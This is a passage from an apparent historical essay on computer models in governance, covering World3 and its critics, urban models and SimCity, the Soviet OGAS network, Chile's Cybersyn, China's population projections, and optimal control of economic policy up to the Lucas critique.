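The size of that collapse depended on a guess about how pollution affects the death rate. Forrester assumed that the rate would double if pollution reached 20 times its 1970 level and increase tenfold if it reached 60 times its 1970 level. Nobody had observed the effects of such pollution on the whole world.

Dennis and Donella Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens developed the model into World3, which they presented in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report to the Club of Rome. All four were former students of Forrester, according to Fisher's *The prophet of unintended consequences* (2005). World3 represents population, industry, farming, non-renewable resources and long-lasting pollution in more detail, but still treats the world as a single unit.

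In its standard run, industry uses up the most accessible resources and has to spend more and more of its capital on extracting the rest. Eventually too little is left to replace worn-out machinery. Industrial output falls, farms lose the fertiliser and equipment they depend on, and deaths rise. The team assumed that the world had enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows at a rate r, a supply that would have lasted s years at a constant rate lasts:

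ln(1 + r × s) / r years

If use of a resource grows 4 percent a year, a supply that would last 250 years at the current rate runs out in about 60, and a 500-year supply in about 76. When the team doubled the resources in World3, growth continued for longer and ended in a pollution crisis. The team then added recycling, cleaner industry, higher crop yields and better birth control, and growth still stopped before 2100. The model reached a lasting balance only when the team also held population and capital steady from 1975. Starting in 2000 was too late.

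The book described these runs as predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word". They were meant to show patterns, such as whether growth levels off or overshoots and collapses, not values for particular years. Many readers took them as forecasts anyway. In 1994 the sociologist Paul Starr wrote in The American Prospect that nearly all the resources the report had expected to be scarce by the 1990s were cheaper than in 1972 and had larger known reserves. This is a fair criticism of anyone who used the book's table of reserves as a timetable. In that table, oil would last 20 years if consumption kept growing, but 50 if reserves turned out to be five times larger. Prices and reserves in the 1990s are weak evidence against World3's standard run, in which the collapse comes in the twenty-first century.

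### Sussex and Bariloche

A group at the University of Sussex published the most detailed critique, *Thinking about the Future* (1973), which appeared in the United States as *Models of Doom*. The group reran the model and found that assuming steady yearly progress in finding resources, recycling them and controlling pollution could postpone the collapse indefinitely. Christopher Freeman, one of the editors, called the model "Malthus with a computer", after the economist who had argued that population would outrun food.

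The difference arises because World3's cleaner technology was a one-time improvement, while its economy grew every year. If output grows by 4 percent a year, halving the pollution from each unit of output delays the rise in pollution by about 18 years, close to the 20-year delay in a similar run of Forrester's earlier model. If pollution per unit falls by about 4 percent every year, total pollution never rises. The conclusion depends on whether technology can keep improving as fast as the economy grows over a century, which neither team could learn from the model.

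The *Limits* team replied that it was wrong to assume technology would arrive whenever needed, because it costs money, takes decades to spread and often has side effects. The team also traced the dispute to two views of humanity, one in which human ingenuity has no fixed limits and another in which people are one species among many and depend on the same natural systems. In doing so, it admitted that data alone would not settle the argument. But the team bore the heavier burden of proof, because it wanted governments to give up growth based on its assumption.

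Marie Jahoda, another of the Sussex editors, objected that such models lacked the human element. *Endogenizing Politics* describes how modellers also began to have doubts. In 1979 the director of the institute near Vienna where they held their conferences said he was pleased that nobody had proposed another world model of this type for the institute to build. Work had already begun in Berlin on GLOBUS, a model that added politics.

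In Argentina, Amílcar Herrera and colleagues at the Bariloche Foundation thought that the *Limits* team had asked the wrong question. They argued that the catastrophe had already happened for much of the world's population, and that its causes were inequality and the misuse of power, not physical limits. Their report, *Catastrophe or New Society?* (1976), began with the goal that everyone should have enough food, decent housing, basic education and health care. The computer then searched for the allocation of labour and capital among these and other uses that would raise life expectancy the most.

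The model divided the world into the rich countries, Latin America, Africa and Asia. In its main run, Latin America met everyone's basic needs by the early 1990s and Africa did so some years later, but Asia ran short of farmland. The report presented this as a demonstration that a fairer society was materially possible, not as a forecast. The Argentine team wanted to find out what people could achieve if they agreed to change, whereas World3's users had asked what would happen if people carried on as before. But the team, whose country came under military rule in March 1976, had no equation for how people would reach that agreement.

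### Fifty years of data

In the basic run of Forrester's own model, the quality of life falls far enough by 2020 to stop population growth. But the world's population was still growing then, and it passed 8 billion in 2022.

World3 has done better. The Australian physicist Graham Turner found in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008) that data from 1970 to 2000 fitted the standard run well. But in that run industrial output per person begins to fall around 2015, and actual output has continued to rise. Gaya Herrington compared four scenarios with more recent data in *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021). The two that fitted best were one with doubled resources, which ends in a collapse from pollution, and one with rapid technological progress, which avoids collapse. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit the data up to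 recent years. Their version still overshoots and collapses, with somewhat higher and later peaks.

These comparisons cover a period in which nearly everything rises. The scenarios stay close together until about 2020, so a good fit before then cannot show which one the world is following. Any reasonable model of a growing world would also have got much of the rise right. Some variables are compared using substitutes, such as carbon dioxide for World3's pollution, even though pollution in the model acts mainly by poisoning people and farmland. Nebel's new parameters fit the model better to past data, but its collapse still follows from the relationships that the Sussex group disputed.

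### A requiem for large models

Many city planners had built large models in the 1960s, mainly to forecast land use and traffic. They paid little attention to Forrester, and by 1973 they were losing faith in their own work. That year, in *Requiem for Large-Scale Models*, Douglass Lee blamed the models' limited success on their need for large amounts of data and on a complexity that their intended users could not understand. He listed seven faults. Some models were designed to do everything at once but produced results too coarse to use in actual decisions. In others, the equations did not behave as their builders claimed, and errors were hard to find. Lee advised planners to start from a particular policy problem and build the simplest model that would help with it.

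Garry Brewer's *Politicians, Bureaucrats and the Consultant*, also from 1973, came to similar conclusions about two federally funded models built for San Francisco and Pittsburgh. The San Francisco model was meant to forecast how redevelopment would affect the housing market. *Problems in Urban Modeling* (DeLeon, 1973) notes that Brewer judged the models on ethical and practical grounds as well as technical ones, and recommends the book to politicians and consultants.

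Modellers answered that many of these faults came from the computers of the time. By the late 1980s they spoke of a renaissance. In 1994 Michael Wegener described about a dozen urban models in practical use around the world, and Britton Harris argued that planners could not avoid modelling, because they had to compare the consequences of plans somehow. Paul Waddell later developed UrbanSim, which simulates individual households and buildings and has public code. Cheap computers and digital maps have largely dealt with Lee's complaints about cost and data. They have done less to reduce complexity, because faster computers let modellers add more detail. Puy and Saltelli (2022), in *Mind the hubris in mathematical modeling*, warn that each added detail can add uncertainty, and that modellers become attached to their models.

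Alfeld's experience supports Lee's advice. The simple models in Concord began with two stocks, and residents understood them well enough to argue about them. At Palm Coast, a planned town in Florida, the developer's planners also learned the method, but the developer was using the model partly to argue against building a fixed share of affordable housing every year. Alfeld mentions that the work intensified before official hearings and paused once the permits were granted.

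### SimCity and SimHealth

The city model that reached the most people was SimCity, a video game that came out in 1989 and had sold two million copies by 1994. Its designer, Will Wright, was a programmer with no training in urban planning. While designing a game about bombing islands, he found that he preferred building them. He read Forrester, whose simulated city had no map, and added a map to his own. The player sets taxes, builds roads and power stations, and marks out zones for homes, shops and industry. Simulated people move in if conditions are right.

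Starr played SimCity with his children. When he complained to his eleven-year-old daughter that it was biased against mixing homes and shops in one area, she answered, "It's just the way the game works." Wright called the underlying model a "capitalistic land value ecology". It assumes, for instance, that a city sells 70 percent of its industrial output elsewhere, so a new city has to begin with industry. Players cannot see or change such rules, and to build a thriving city they have to learn to act as if the rules were true.

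Gerber (2026), in *When Theory Falters and Simulations Seduce*, is more hopeful about games. He argues that players discover a simulation's logic by acting on it repeatedly, which makes them better at questioning simulations in general. Players can learn how the game responds to a tax cut, but they have to look outside it to find out whether real cities respond the same way. Starr worried little about SimCity because its numbers were so obviously fictional.

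He was much harder on SimHealth, a game about American health care reform, because it was presented as a simulation of real proposals. Players begin by choosing their values on two scales, one from liberty to equality and the other from community to efficiency, so more of one value always means less of its opposite. But a national insurance plan that covers everyone may also give people more freedom to change jobs, and a less wasteful system has more to spend on the community. Players can adjust some of the game's assumptions but cannot reject the scales, so they practise treating equality as a loss of liberty without being given an argument for that view.

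Starr had met the same problem while helping to develop President Clinton's health plan. When he criticised an assumption in the model that the Congressional Budget Office was likely to use, a colleague told him not to bother. Washington insiders sorted ideas for controlling costs into "scoreable" and "unscoreable", depending on whether they expected the office to credit the ideas with savings. As one of the plan's designers, Starr had reason to resent the office, though he acknowledged that it had treated the plan's limits on insurance premiums as completely effective. He wanted models to be more open, and thought that people were safer with many competing models than with one. He made an exception for Congress, which needed a single official forecast to enforce its own budget rules.

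## Did any country build a cybernetic system for governing?

No country has completed one, but three governments went further than most. The Soviet Union spent most of the 1960s considering a national computer network for managing its economy but never built it. Chile built part of a system for running nationalised industry before a military coup ended the work. In China, a missile scientist calculated how many children each woman should have, and the government adopted a policy close to his answer.

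### From pseudoscience to party program

In May 1950 the Soviet journalist Boris Agapov mocked Wiener and the American fascination with "thinking machines". Slava Gerovitch (2015), in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*, concludes that Agapov had not read Wiener's *Cybernetics* and knew of the subject only from an issue of Time magazine, possibly largely from its cover. Other writers took the article as a signal from the authorities. Libraries withdrew Wiener's book, and in 1954 a philosophical dictionary called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience". Benjamin Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, found no direct evidence that Stalin took part, and thinks the critics were attacking America more than anything specific to cybernetics.

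Soviet engineers were building computers for work on the hydrogen bomb and missile defence. To escape suspicion, they said "storage" instead of "memory" and avoided comparing machines to minds. Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, argues that this caution confined computers to mathematical physics and ruled out biological and social models. The weapons programs also left few machines for civilians.

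Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, found Wiener's book in a secret military library in 1952 and decided it was serious science. In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, he and two well-known mathematicians, Aleksei Lyapunov and Sergei Sobolev, defended it in a leading philosophy journal. They presented Wiener as a critic of capitalism and used the computer, rather than the self-correcting device, as the model for every control system.

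Fields that Stalin's ideologists had suppressed then resumed under the name of cybernetics. Genetics returned as "biological cybernetics" and mathematical economics as "economic cybernetics". The Communist Party's 1961 program listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) recounts that economists now described the whole Soviet economy as a cybernetic system with an enormous number of control loops. This was an easy description to make because Moscow already collected reports from every factory and sent back orders.

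### Glushkov's network

In a 1959 report, Kitov proposed that the Defence Ministry's computer centres should also process data for the civilian economy. Peters notes that recent research credits Kitov with the first proposal anywhere for a nationwide computer network for civilian use. The report also criticised the ministry for neglecting computers, and a ministry commission reviewed it. Malinovsky, in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, records that Kitov lost his job and his party membership.

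Viktor Glushkov, the mathematician who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in 1962, although he knew what had happened to Kitov. Alexei Kosygin, who became prime minister two years later, supported him. Glushkov spent a week studying the Central Statistical Administration, sat in on decisions at the state planning agency and visited about a hundred factories, mines and farms in 1963 alone.

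Glushkov's plan, later known by the Russian initials OGAS, called for about a hundred large computer centres in industrial cities, linked by fast lines, and some 20,000 smaller ones. Authorised users would be able to consult the system's data from anywhere in the network. The data would also feed mathematical models for managing the economy, and electronic payments would replace cash. The president of the Academy of Sciences thought the payments would only cause controversy and persuaded Glushkov to leave them out.

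Glushkov warned Kosygin that the network would be harder to build than the space and nuclear programs combined. Malinovsky puts Glushkov's estimate of the cost at 20 billion rubles, while Peters's later book on the project gives at least 100 billion. Estimates that far apart make it hard to take seriously Glushkov's promise that the network would start paying for itself within five years.

The head of the Central Statistical Administration objected that Lenin had initiated the agency. A government commission cut the economic models from the plan and kept only the network, which removed the main reason for building it. The Politburo, the party's highest body, considered OGAS on 1 October 1970, with Kosygin and the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, absent. The finance minister opposed the project because the rival statistical administration would run it, which he saw as a threat to his ministry.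 Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation* quotes Peters's description of the outcome as "neither fully rejected nor approved". The next party congress endorsed only the expansion of local systems.

### Why the ministries resisted

Gerovitch compares the industrial ministries to fiefdoms that did not want to share information or decision-making power. A ministry that reported its own figures could hide spare capacity and ask for an easier target, which would be harder if planners could see its factories' records directly. In the 1970s each ministry built its own computer system, incompatible with the others, and the additional computers did not change who controlled what.

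According to Gerovitch, the number of documents in circulation rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to 800 billion by the mid-1980s. The second figure works out to about eight a day for every Soviet citizen, so it must include very minor records or be too high. He also writes that a factory manager needed more than sixty signatures to get approval to produce an ordinary flat iron.

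Peters mainly blames unregulated competition among self-interested institutions and officials. In an excerpt from his book's introduction, published in e-flux's *How Not to Network a Nation*, he writes that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists". By contrast, he argues that ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, benefited from well-managed state subsidies and cooperation among researchers.

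ARPANET is a useful but uneven comparison, because its designers wanted research groups to share computers, which threatened no ministry, while Glushkov wanted to change how the Soviet Union ran its economy. An American proposal to put every corporation's accounts on one government network would have met resistance too.

A better comparison is with the projects Glushkov's institute completed. In 1965 the director of a television factory in Lvov asked for a computer system to manage production and promised his full support. Glushkov sent a team of fifteen, some of whom lived in Lvov almost the whole time and sometimes worked more than twelve hours a day. The system was running after two years. A later version was supposed to become the standard for 600 systems in nine defence ministries, but most of the ministries preferred their own. The institute could therefore build a production management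 system when one manager had authority over the whole factory and wanted it.

The country was also short of computers. Baltic Worlds reports that the Moscow institute responsible for the economic side of the network got its first machine in 1967, a slow one that it had to install in a local high school. The institute's first network linked two computers. When its economists asked the Defence Ministry to share a military network, the ministry refused, explaining that it already got all the money it asked for and that cooperation would end that arrangement.

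American intelligence mistook Soviet plans for achievements. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have self-teaching computers managing whole industries. Kennedy had his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set up an expert panel that included Herbert Simon, who later called the CIA's report "a fairy story". Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 and could find only one modern automated factory, a champagne bottling plant.

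### Could a computer replace the market?

In a review of Peters's book, the historian Loren Graham describes the hope behind the network, that computers would rescue the planned economy by handling what people in central offices could not. Even with willing ministries and enough computers, planners would have needed a way to turn the data into a plan. Since 1920, when Ludwig von Mises claimed that socialism made rational calculation impossible, economists had been arguing about whether such a method could exist. Mises reasoned that factories and machines would have no prices without a market for them, so planners could not tell which use of them was worth more.

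The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that a planning board could find prices by trial and error, a process that works by feedback, like a thermostat. Suppose that at a price of p rubles a ton, buyers want 100 − 2p tons of nails and factories offer 10 + p. At 20 rubles, buyers want 60 tons and factories offer 30. The board raises the price by 0.2 rubles for each missing ton, which brings it to 26 rubles and cuts the shortage to 12 tons. Applying the same rule again cuts the shortage to 4.8 tons. With further increases the price approaches 30 rubles, where buyers want 40 tons and factories offer the same amount.

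In *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967 after his death, Lange wrote that he could now answer his critics more simply, because planners could put the supply and demand equations into a computer and have the solution in less than a second. He called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". The usual analogy compares government to a computer, but Lange compared the market to one, which a government could replace with a faster machine. He did not want to abolish markets altogether. He accepted that some economic problems would exceed any computer's capacity, and he thought computers were most useful for planning long-term investment, where current prices are a poor guide.

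Friedrich Hayek had already attacked the premise in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that nobody has all the numbers the equations need. Much of the knowledge that matters in an economy is about a particular time and place, such as which lorry is returning half empty or which machine will break if the foreman runs it at full speed. People often cannot put such knowledge into a statistical report, and it may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Prices make such reports unnecessary. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users start to use less of it without knowing why it rose.

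Glushkov's network would have partly answered this objection by carrying detailed figures quickly. It would have helped less with knowledge that people never write down, and it would have done nothing about their reasons to lie. Soviet managers had strong reasons to lie, since a factory that beat its target one year would probably get a higher one the next. Kenneth Arrow, an economist on Wiesner's panel, identified a related weakness when he observed that the Soviets were gathering huge amounts of economic data that nobody knew how to use well.

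Market prices are incomplete too, since they leave out the harm from pollution that nobody pays for and give more weight to the wants of people with more money. Hayek's argument shows what a central planner would lack, but it doesn't establish that prices contain everything a society needs to know.

Cosma Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) considers how long it would take to calculate a plan if the planners had honest and complete data. It discusses linear programming, the standard method for finding the best plan when resources are limited. With the general algorithms he discussed, the work grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5, so ten times as many variables take about 3,000 times as long. The Soviet economy had around 12 million kinds of product. If a plan also specifies each product's location, from a hundred districts, and its week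 of delivery, the calculation takes trillions of times longer than for the products alone.

The economists Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell have long replied that planners can take advantage of how few inputs each product uses. If the average product needs 100 others, the table for 12 million products contains 1.2 billion figures, and fifty passes through it take about 60 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. This gives a consistent plan, with enough steel for the cars and enough coal for the steel, but it does not find the best plan, because someone has already chosen the final output and one method for making each product.

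The argument from complexity is the weakest of the three against planning, since faster computers and better algorithms keep increasing the size of the problems that can be solved. It also applies to markets. Computer scientists have shown that in some standard models, finding the prices that balance every market is a very hard problem, so real markets probably do not solve it either. Shalizi's more lasting objection is that a computer can find the best plan only after someone has defined "best", and people disagree about that.

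### Three responses to twelve disturbances

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, doubted that a central office could ever process everything that happened in an economy, and he wanted to design a government that did not have to. Peters told CaMP Anthropology that both Beer and the designers of OGAS pictured a network as a nervous system. But Beer started from a law formulated by the psychiatrist Ross Ashby, whose *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) set out the limits of any controller.

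Ashby called the number of different states that something can take its variety. His law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Suppose a ministry faces twelve disturbances, such as a strike or a drought, and has three responses, A, B and C. Suppose also that the same response to two different disturbances never has the same result. Each outcome can then occur only once under each response, so it can cover at most three disturbances. The ministry's best strategy looks like this:

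| Outcome | Disturbance it meets with A | Disturbance it meets with B | Disturbance it meets with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

If twelve different disturbances can occur and a ministry has only three responses, at least four outcomes remain possible, however clever the ministry is. It would need at least twelve responses to keep the outcome the same whatever happens. Meeting this minimum, set by Ashby's law of requisite variety, doesn't guarantee success, because the responses may be useless.

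The second assumption is often too strict. A warehouse full of flour is a single response that protects a city equally well against a late train, a broken mill and a strike. The law is most useful as a warning against controlling many unlike things with one rule. A controller can acquire more responses or reduce the number of disturbances that reach it, and Beer wanted to do both. Factories would solve most problems themselves, and the ministry would hear only about the rest.

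Beer worked this out in his viable system model, which he based on the human nervous system. It has five parts:

1. The operating units, such as individual textile mills.
2. Coordination between the units, for example a schedule that stops two mills from claiming the same cotton.
3. Day-to-day management of the units as a whole, including how much money each gets.
4. Planning, which looks at the outside world and the future.
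5. Policy, which settles conflicts between present operations and future plans.

Each operating unit contains the same five parts on a smaller scale, so the model describes a mill, the textile industry and the whole economy in the same way. The model does not determine how much freedom each unit should have. Beer thought higher levels should interfere only as much as the whole needed to survive, but somebody has to judge how much that is.

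### What Chile built

In July 1971 Beer received a letter from Fernando Flores, a young engineer in the government of Salvador Allende, Chile's newly elected socialist president. Flores wrote that he could now apply Beer's ideas "on a national scale" (Medina 2012, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*). The government was nationalising companies faster than it could find people to run them.

Beer flew to Santiago that November and explained his model to Allende, who had trained as a doctor. According to *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006), Beer was about to say that the model's fifth part was the president when Allende remarked that it was, at last, the people. The remark made the project's political aim clear, but none of the equipment corresponded to that aim.

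Chile's Project Cybersyn had four components. The first was a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over a line. Chile had very few computers, but the team found several hundred unused telex machines that the previous government had bought. Factories used them to send figures on production, supplies and absent workers to Santiago, where the project had access to a single mainframe.

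The second component was statistical software that compared a factory's output with what it could produce with its existing resources and with what it could produce after investment. If a mill makes 60 tons of cloth but could make 80 with its existing resources and 100 after investment, its productivity is 60/80, or 0.75, and its overall performance is 60/100, or 0.6. The program tested whether a change in such a ratio was random variation, a passing disturbance or the start of a trend. If the change looked serious, the factory's managers got the first warning and a set time to fix the problem. The alert went to the next level only if they failed.

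A third group worked on an economic simulator, written in the language that Forrester's followers used for system dynamics. The group produced some experimental models, but officials did not base policy on them.

The operations room became the project's most famous part. Seven white swivel chairs with buttons in their armrests faced screens showing the state of industry. Graphic designers drew many of the slides by hand, so the displays were only as current as the drawings, even though the room looked automatic.

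Medina reports that by May 1973 the system included about 27 percent of nationalised companies to some degree, and that these companies brought in half of the sector's revenue. This was fast progress for eighteen months of work during an economic crisis. But the information often came too late. In one case, which illustrates Hayek's point about local knowledge, the manager of a cement company noticed that he was running out of coal and travelled to the mine to arrange more. Cybersyn warned him of a possible shortage several days later.

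### The October strike

In October 1972 truck owners went on strike against the government, and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace and connected it to the telex network. Factories reported their shortages, and officials learned which roads were open and where to find trucks that were still running. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day.

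One official later recalled that some 200 trucks helped keep Santiago supplied while about 40,000 were on strike. With so few, good information would have helped officials send them where they were needed most. Nobody can say how much worse the shortages would have been without the telexes. The network helped the government hold out but did not settle the conflict. The strike ended in November, after Allende brought military commanders into his cabinet.

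The telex machines were also the least cybernetic part of Cybersyn. During the strike, officials used the network to talk to one another and made the decisions themselves. The strike did not test the statistical alerts, the simulator or the operations room, which was not yet finished.

### Whose hands were on the controls?

Beer insisted that the system would spread power. He said in February 1973 that he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power", a remark quoted on The Economic Realms. Critics thought the system would concentrate power. British newspapers had reported that January that a computer was running Chile, and Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012) describes a project to let powerful men make decisions about production and labour in real time. The operations room was elsewhere in Santiago, not in the presidential palace as Reason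 says. Allende ordered it moved to the palace only a few days before the coup.

The rule that gave factories the first warning supports Beer, because a minister who wanted to control everything would not have asked for software that kept problems from him. But this protection was only a software setting. Engineers in Santiago chose what to measure and how long a factory had to respond, and they could have removed the delay without changing any telex machines. When modelling the factories, they also dealt mostly with managers, so workers had little of the influence Beer had promised them.

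The strike had already shown how easily the government could use the network for central command. Such control was probably justified in an emergency, but a government that has used it in one crisis is likely to want it again. Beer came to share some of the critics' fears. In a 1973 paper, *On Decybernation*, he complained that officials were adopting separate parts of the technology without changing how they governed, and warned that, used this way, the tools could become instruments of oppression.

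Whether Cybersyn would have decentralised power depended on who had the right to change its settings. Chile had no law or union agreement that protected the time a factory was given to respond. One might have followed, but on 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew Allende, who died in the palace. Officers asked for an explanation of the operations room and then dismantled it.

### Song Jian's population equations

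Song Jian, a Chinese expert on missile guidance, took a much simpler approach than Beer or Glushkov. He treated China's population as a system to be controlled through the number of children per woman. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces his interest to a 1978 trip to Europe, where he learned about population models in the tradition of *The Limits to Growth*.

His group's calculation divided the population by age. For each year, it moved the survivors up one age group and added the babies born to women of childbearing age. The method was common, but the group ran it a hundred years ahead, to 2080. If women went on having three children each, China would have more than 4 billion people. At the recent rate of 2.3, it would have about 2.1 billion, and with one child each about 370 million. The group argued that China could support at most 700 million in the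 long run and therefore had to move quickly to one child per couple.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the spread. A generation replaces itself if women have about 2.1 children on average. If they have three, each generation is about 1.4 times as large as the last, so after three generations births have nearly tripled, whereas if they have one, births fall to about a ninth over the same period. These results are correct if the rate stays constant for a century, but that was the least likely assumption, because Chinese fertility had just fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three.

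Greenhalgh argues that the projections changed the policy. In 1979 the official position was that one child was best and two the most a couple should have. Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a party school, proposed letting couples have two children if they married late and spaced the births, and warned that a one-child rule would leave too few young people to support the old. He and other social scientists had made their calculations by hand, while Song had a missile ministry's computers, precise-looking curves and the prestige of a weapons scientist. Song's figures reached senior leaders early in 1980, and that September the party published an open letter asking its members to have only one child.

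Wang Feng, Yong Cai and Baochang Gu give politics more weight in *Population, Policy, and Politics* (2013), arguing that the scientists supplied a justification for what China's leaders already intended. After Mao's death, the leaders had staked their legitimacy on raising income per person, and fewer births would help them meet their target for 2000. Several called for strict limits before they saw any of Song's curves. By the middle of 1979, Chen Yun, one of the most powerful, wanted a one-child rule.

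The order of events favours the political explanation for why China adopted a harsh limit at all. Greenhalgh's case is stronger on why the limit became one child for almost everybody, since the projections made two children look disastrous. The two accounts are compatible, because leaders who wanted a strict rule had good reason to promote the scientist whose projections implied it was necessary.

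Neither account blames the equations for how officials enforced the rule. In 1983 officials carried out about 20 million sterilisations, most of them on women and many under pressure. Song's model had no variable for such enforcement, or for farming families' need for a son to support the parents in old age. Rural resistance led the government to start letting more couples have a second child in 1984, and many provinces came to allow one if the first was a girl. Fertility stayed above two children per woman for the rest of the decade.

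In Song's equations, the state could raise or lower the number of children per woman at will. China allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021. Births rose briefly in 2016, then fell by half over the next seven years.

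## Can economic policy be computed as a control problem?

In Song Jian's equations, the Chinese state set the birth rate directly. Governments that leave most prices to markets cannot set output or employment directly, but they can change taxes, spending and interest rates. From 1949, economists used methods from control engineering to work out how large such changes should be and when to make them. The approach reached the British Treasury in the 1970s, just as other economists were arguing that it fails when people can foresee what the government will do.

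### Phillips's machine and his rules

Bill Phillips was a New Zealand electrical engineer who had built a secret radio in a Japanese prison camp. After the war he took a sociology degree at the London School of Economics, but became more interested in building a machine that used water to represent money flowing through the economy. His former student Nicholas Barr (2014) describes the machine as seven feet tall, with clear plastic tubes. Water left the main flow as savings, taxes and imports, and returned as investment, government spending and exports. Phillips demonstrated it at a leading economics seminar in late 1949 with the support of the economist James Meade, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Phillips Machine*.

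If half of every extra pound of income leaves the flow, opening the valve for government spending by £1 billion a year raises income by £2 billion, at which point the outflows have also grown by £1 billion. The machine also showed how income moved to its new level. Phillips called it "a calculating machine for solving differential equations", which are equations for how fast things change. Scobie (2020), in *If Bill Phillips were Governor*, stresses that Phillips built it for teaching, and cites the criticism that it could not represent people who look ahead.

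In 1954 Phillips published rules that a government could follow to steady the economy. Suppose a fall in exports pushes output 10 units below its target, and each unit of extra government spending adds one unit of output. Under a proportional rule, the government sets extra spending in proportion to the current gap. If it spends one extra unit for each unit of the gap, output settles 5 units below target. The gap cannot close completely, because the extra spending would then stop.

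An integral rule responds to the accumulated gap, so spending keeps rising until the gap has gone. If the government adds half of the remaining gap each quarter, the gap falls from 10 to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. But if its figures are a quarter old, it overshoots, as the imaginary housing ministry discussed earlier did with the same rule. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* gives the example of a car's cruise control that cannot hold 60 uphill and compensates by going 80 on the other side. A derivative rule responds to how fast the gap is changing, so it holds spending back when the gap is closing quickly. Phillips found that a government would usually need some of all three.

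### Instruments, targets and penalties

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who directed his country's Central Planning Bureau, worked on the problem of several targets at once. His rule was that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has targets. Suppose it wants to raise output by 4 and the trade balance by 1. Each unit of spending, s, adds 2 to output but takes 0.5 from the trade balance, because people buy more imports. Each percent of devaluation, d, adds 0.5 to both. The government has to solve two equations:

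2s + 0.5d = 4

−0.5s + 0.5d = 1

The answer is to raise spending by 1.2 and devalue by 3.2 percent. Raising output by 4 through spending alone would worsen the trade balance by 1.

Unlike Tinbergen's rule, optimal control deals with timing and with targets that a government cannot reach together. Engineers developed it for rockets, and economists took it up in the 1960s. The analyst gives each missed target a penalty, usually the square of the miss multiplied by a weight, and a computer searches for the path of taxes and spending with the lowest total penalty over several years. In January 1976 the Federal Reserve's staff gave its policymakers an overview of the method (Kalchbrenner (1976), in *Interim Staff Report*).

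### A controller for Britain

Jeremy Bray, a British politician with a background in control theory, thought Britain was well suited to optimal control because one government commanded Parliament, the Treasury and the Bank of England. He also thought Britain needed a better method. Budd (1975), in *The Debate on Fine-Tuning*, counts five major fiscal packages between the spring budgets of 1973 and 1975. Bray (1974), in *Predictive Control of a Stochastic Model of the U.K. Economy*, observed that governments almost never pursued a policy if forecasts put the economy more than 0.5 percent of national output off course a year ahead, but the standard error of his own model's forecast was 1.75 percent.

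Bray played Chancellor using that model, setting a budget for each year from 1974 to 1978 while the computer added random shocks. In 1976 he saw a strong trade balance and raised the value of the pound by 10 percent in two steps. The next forecast showed a deficit, so he devalued by 10 percent, but the simulated year ended with a surplus of £838 million. He concluded that his corrections had not clearly improved on leaving policy alone.

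This tested existing practice, and Bray argued that an optimal controller could not do worse than making no corrections. That is true in a model whose equations stay the same whatever the controller does. To find the weights, he proposed asking politicians to rate, from 0 to 10, the priority they would give to another 1 percent of consumer spending or 1 percent less inflation. He drew up different priorities for a Labour and a Conservative government, so a change of government would change the program's instructions but not its equations.

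Bray returned to Parliament as a Labour member in October 1974. The *Industry Act 1975, Schedule 5*, required the Treasury to keep a computer model of the economy, let members of the public run it on their own assumptions for a fee, and publish forecasts at least twice a year. HM Treasury's *Industry Bill* (1979) shows that a new Chancellor soon asked about repealing this "Bray requirement", but it was still law in 1996.

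The Treasury also set up a committee under James Ball of the London Business School to judge whether optimal control was feasible and useful in the Treasury (Hansard, *Committee on Policy Optimisation*). The committee's report appeared in April 1978. *Optimal control of stochastic non-linear models* (Hall, Harnett and Stephenson, 1988) lists three difficulties from the debate around the report: nobody was sure which model was right or had a suitable statement of the government's aims, and people would change their behaviour when policy changed.

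A Conservative MP, Terence Higgins, saw no reason why ministers should not state their objectives explicitly, but the minister replying made no commitment (Hansard (1978)). That July the government promised three more research economists and a larger role for academic advisers, and said optimisation methods would "continue to be studied" (Hansard's *Policy Optimisation*). Ministers had a good political reason not to write down how many jobs they would give up to cut inflation by a point, since the opposition would have quoted the number.

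Hall and his colleagues at the Bank of England applied optimal control to a model of about 600 variables, using government spending to keep the current account in balance. When they took account of random shocks, the average outcome typically missed its target by 84 percent less. They thought uncertainty about the model was now the main obstacle, because economists had already written an enormous amount about how people react to policy.

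### The Lucas critique

Dominique Dubarle warned in 1948 that the players in human affairs change the rules during the game. The American economist Robert Lucas made a similar point about the equations in economic models in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists estimate a model from how people behaved in the past, and that behaviour depended partly on the policies people expected. A new policy changes what people expect and therefore how they behave. So economists cannot rely on the old equations to predict the new policy's effects, however well those equations fit the past.

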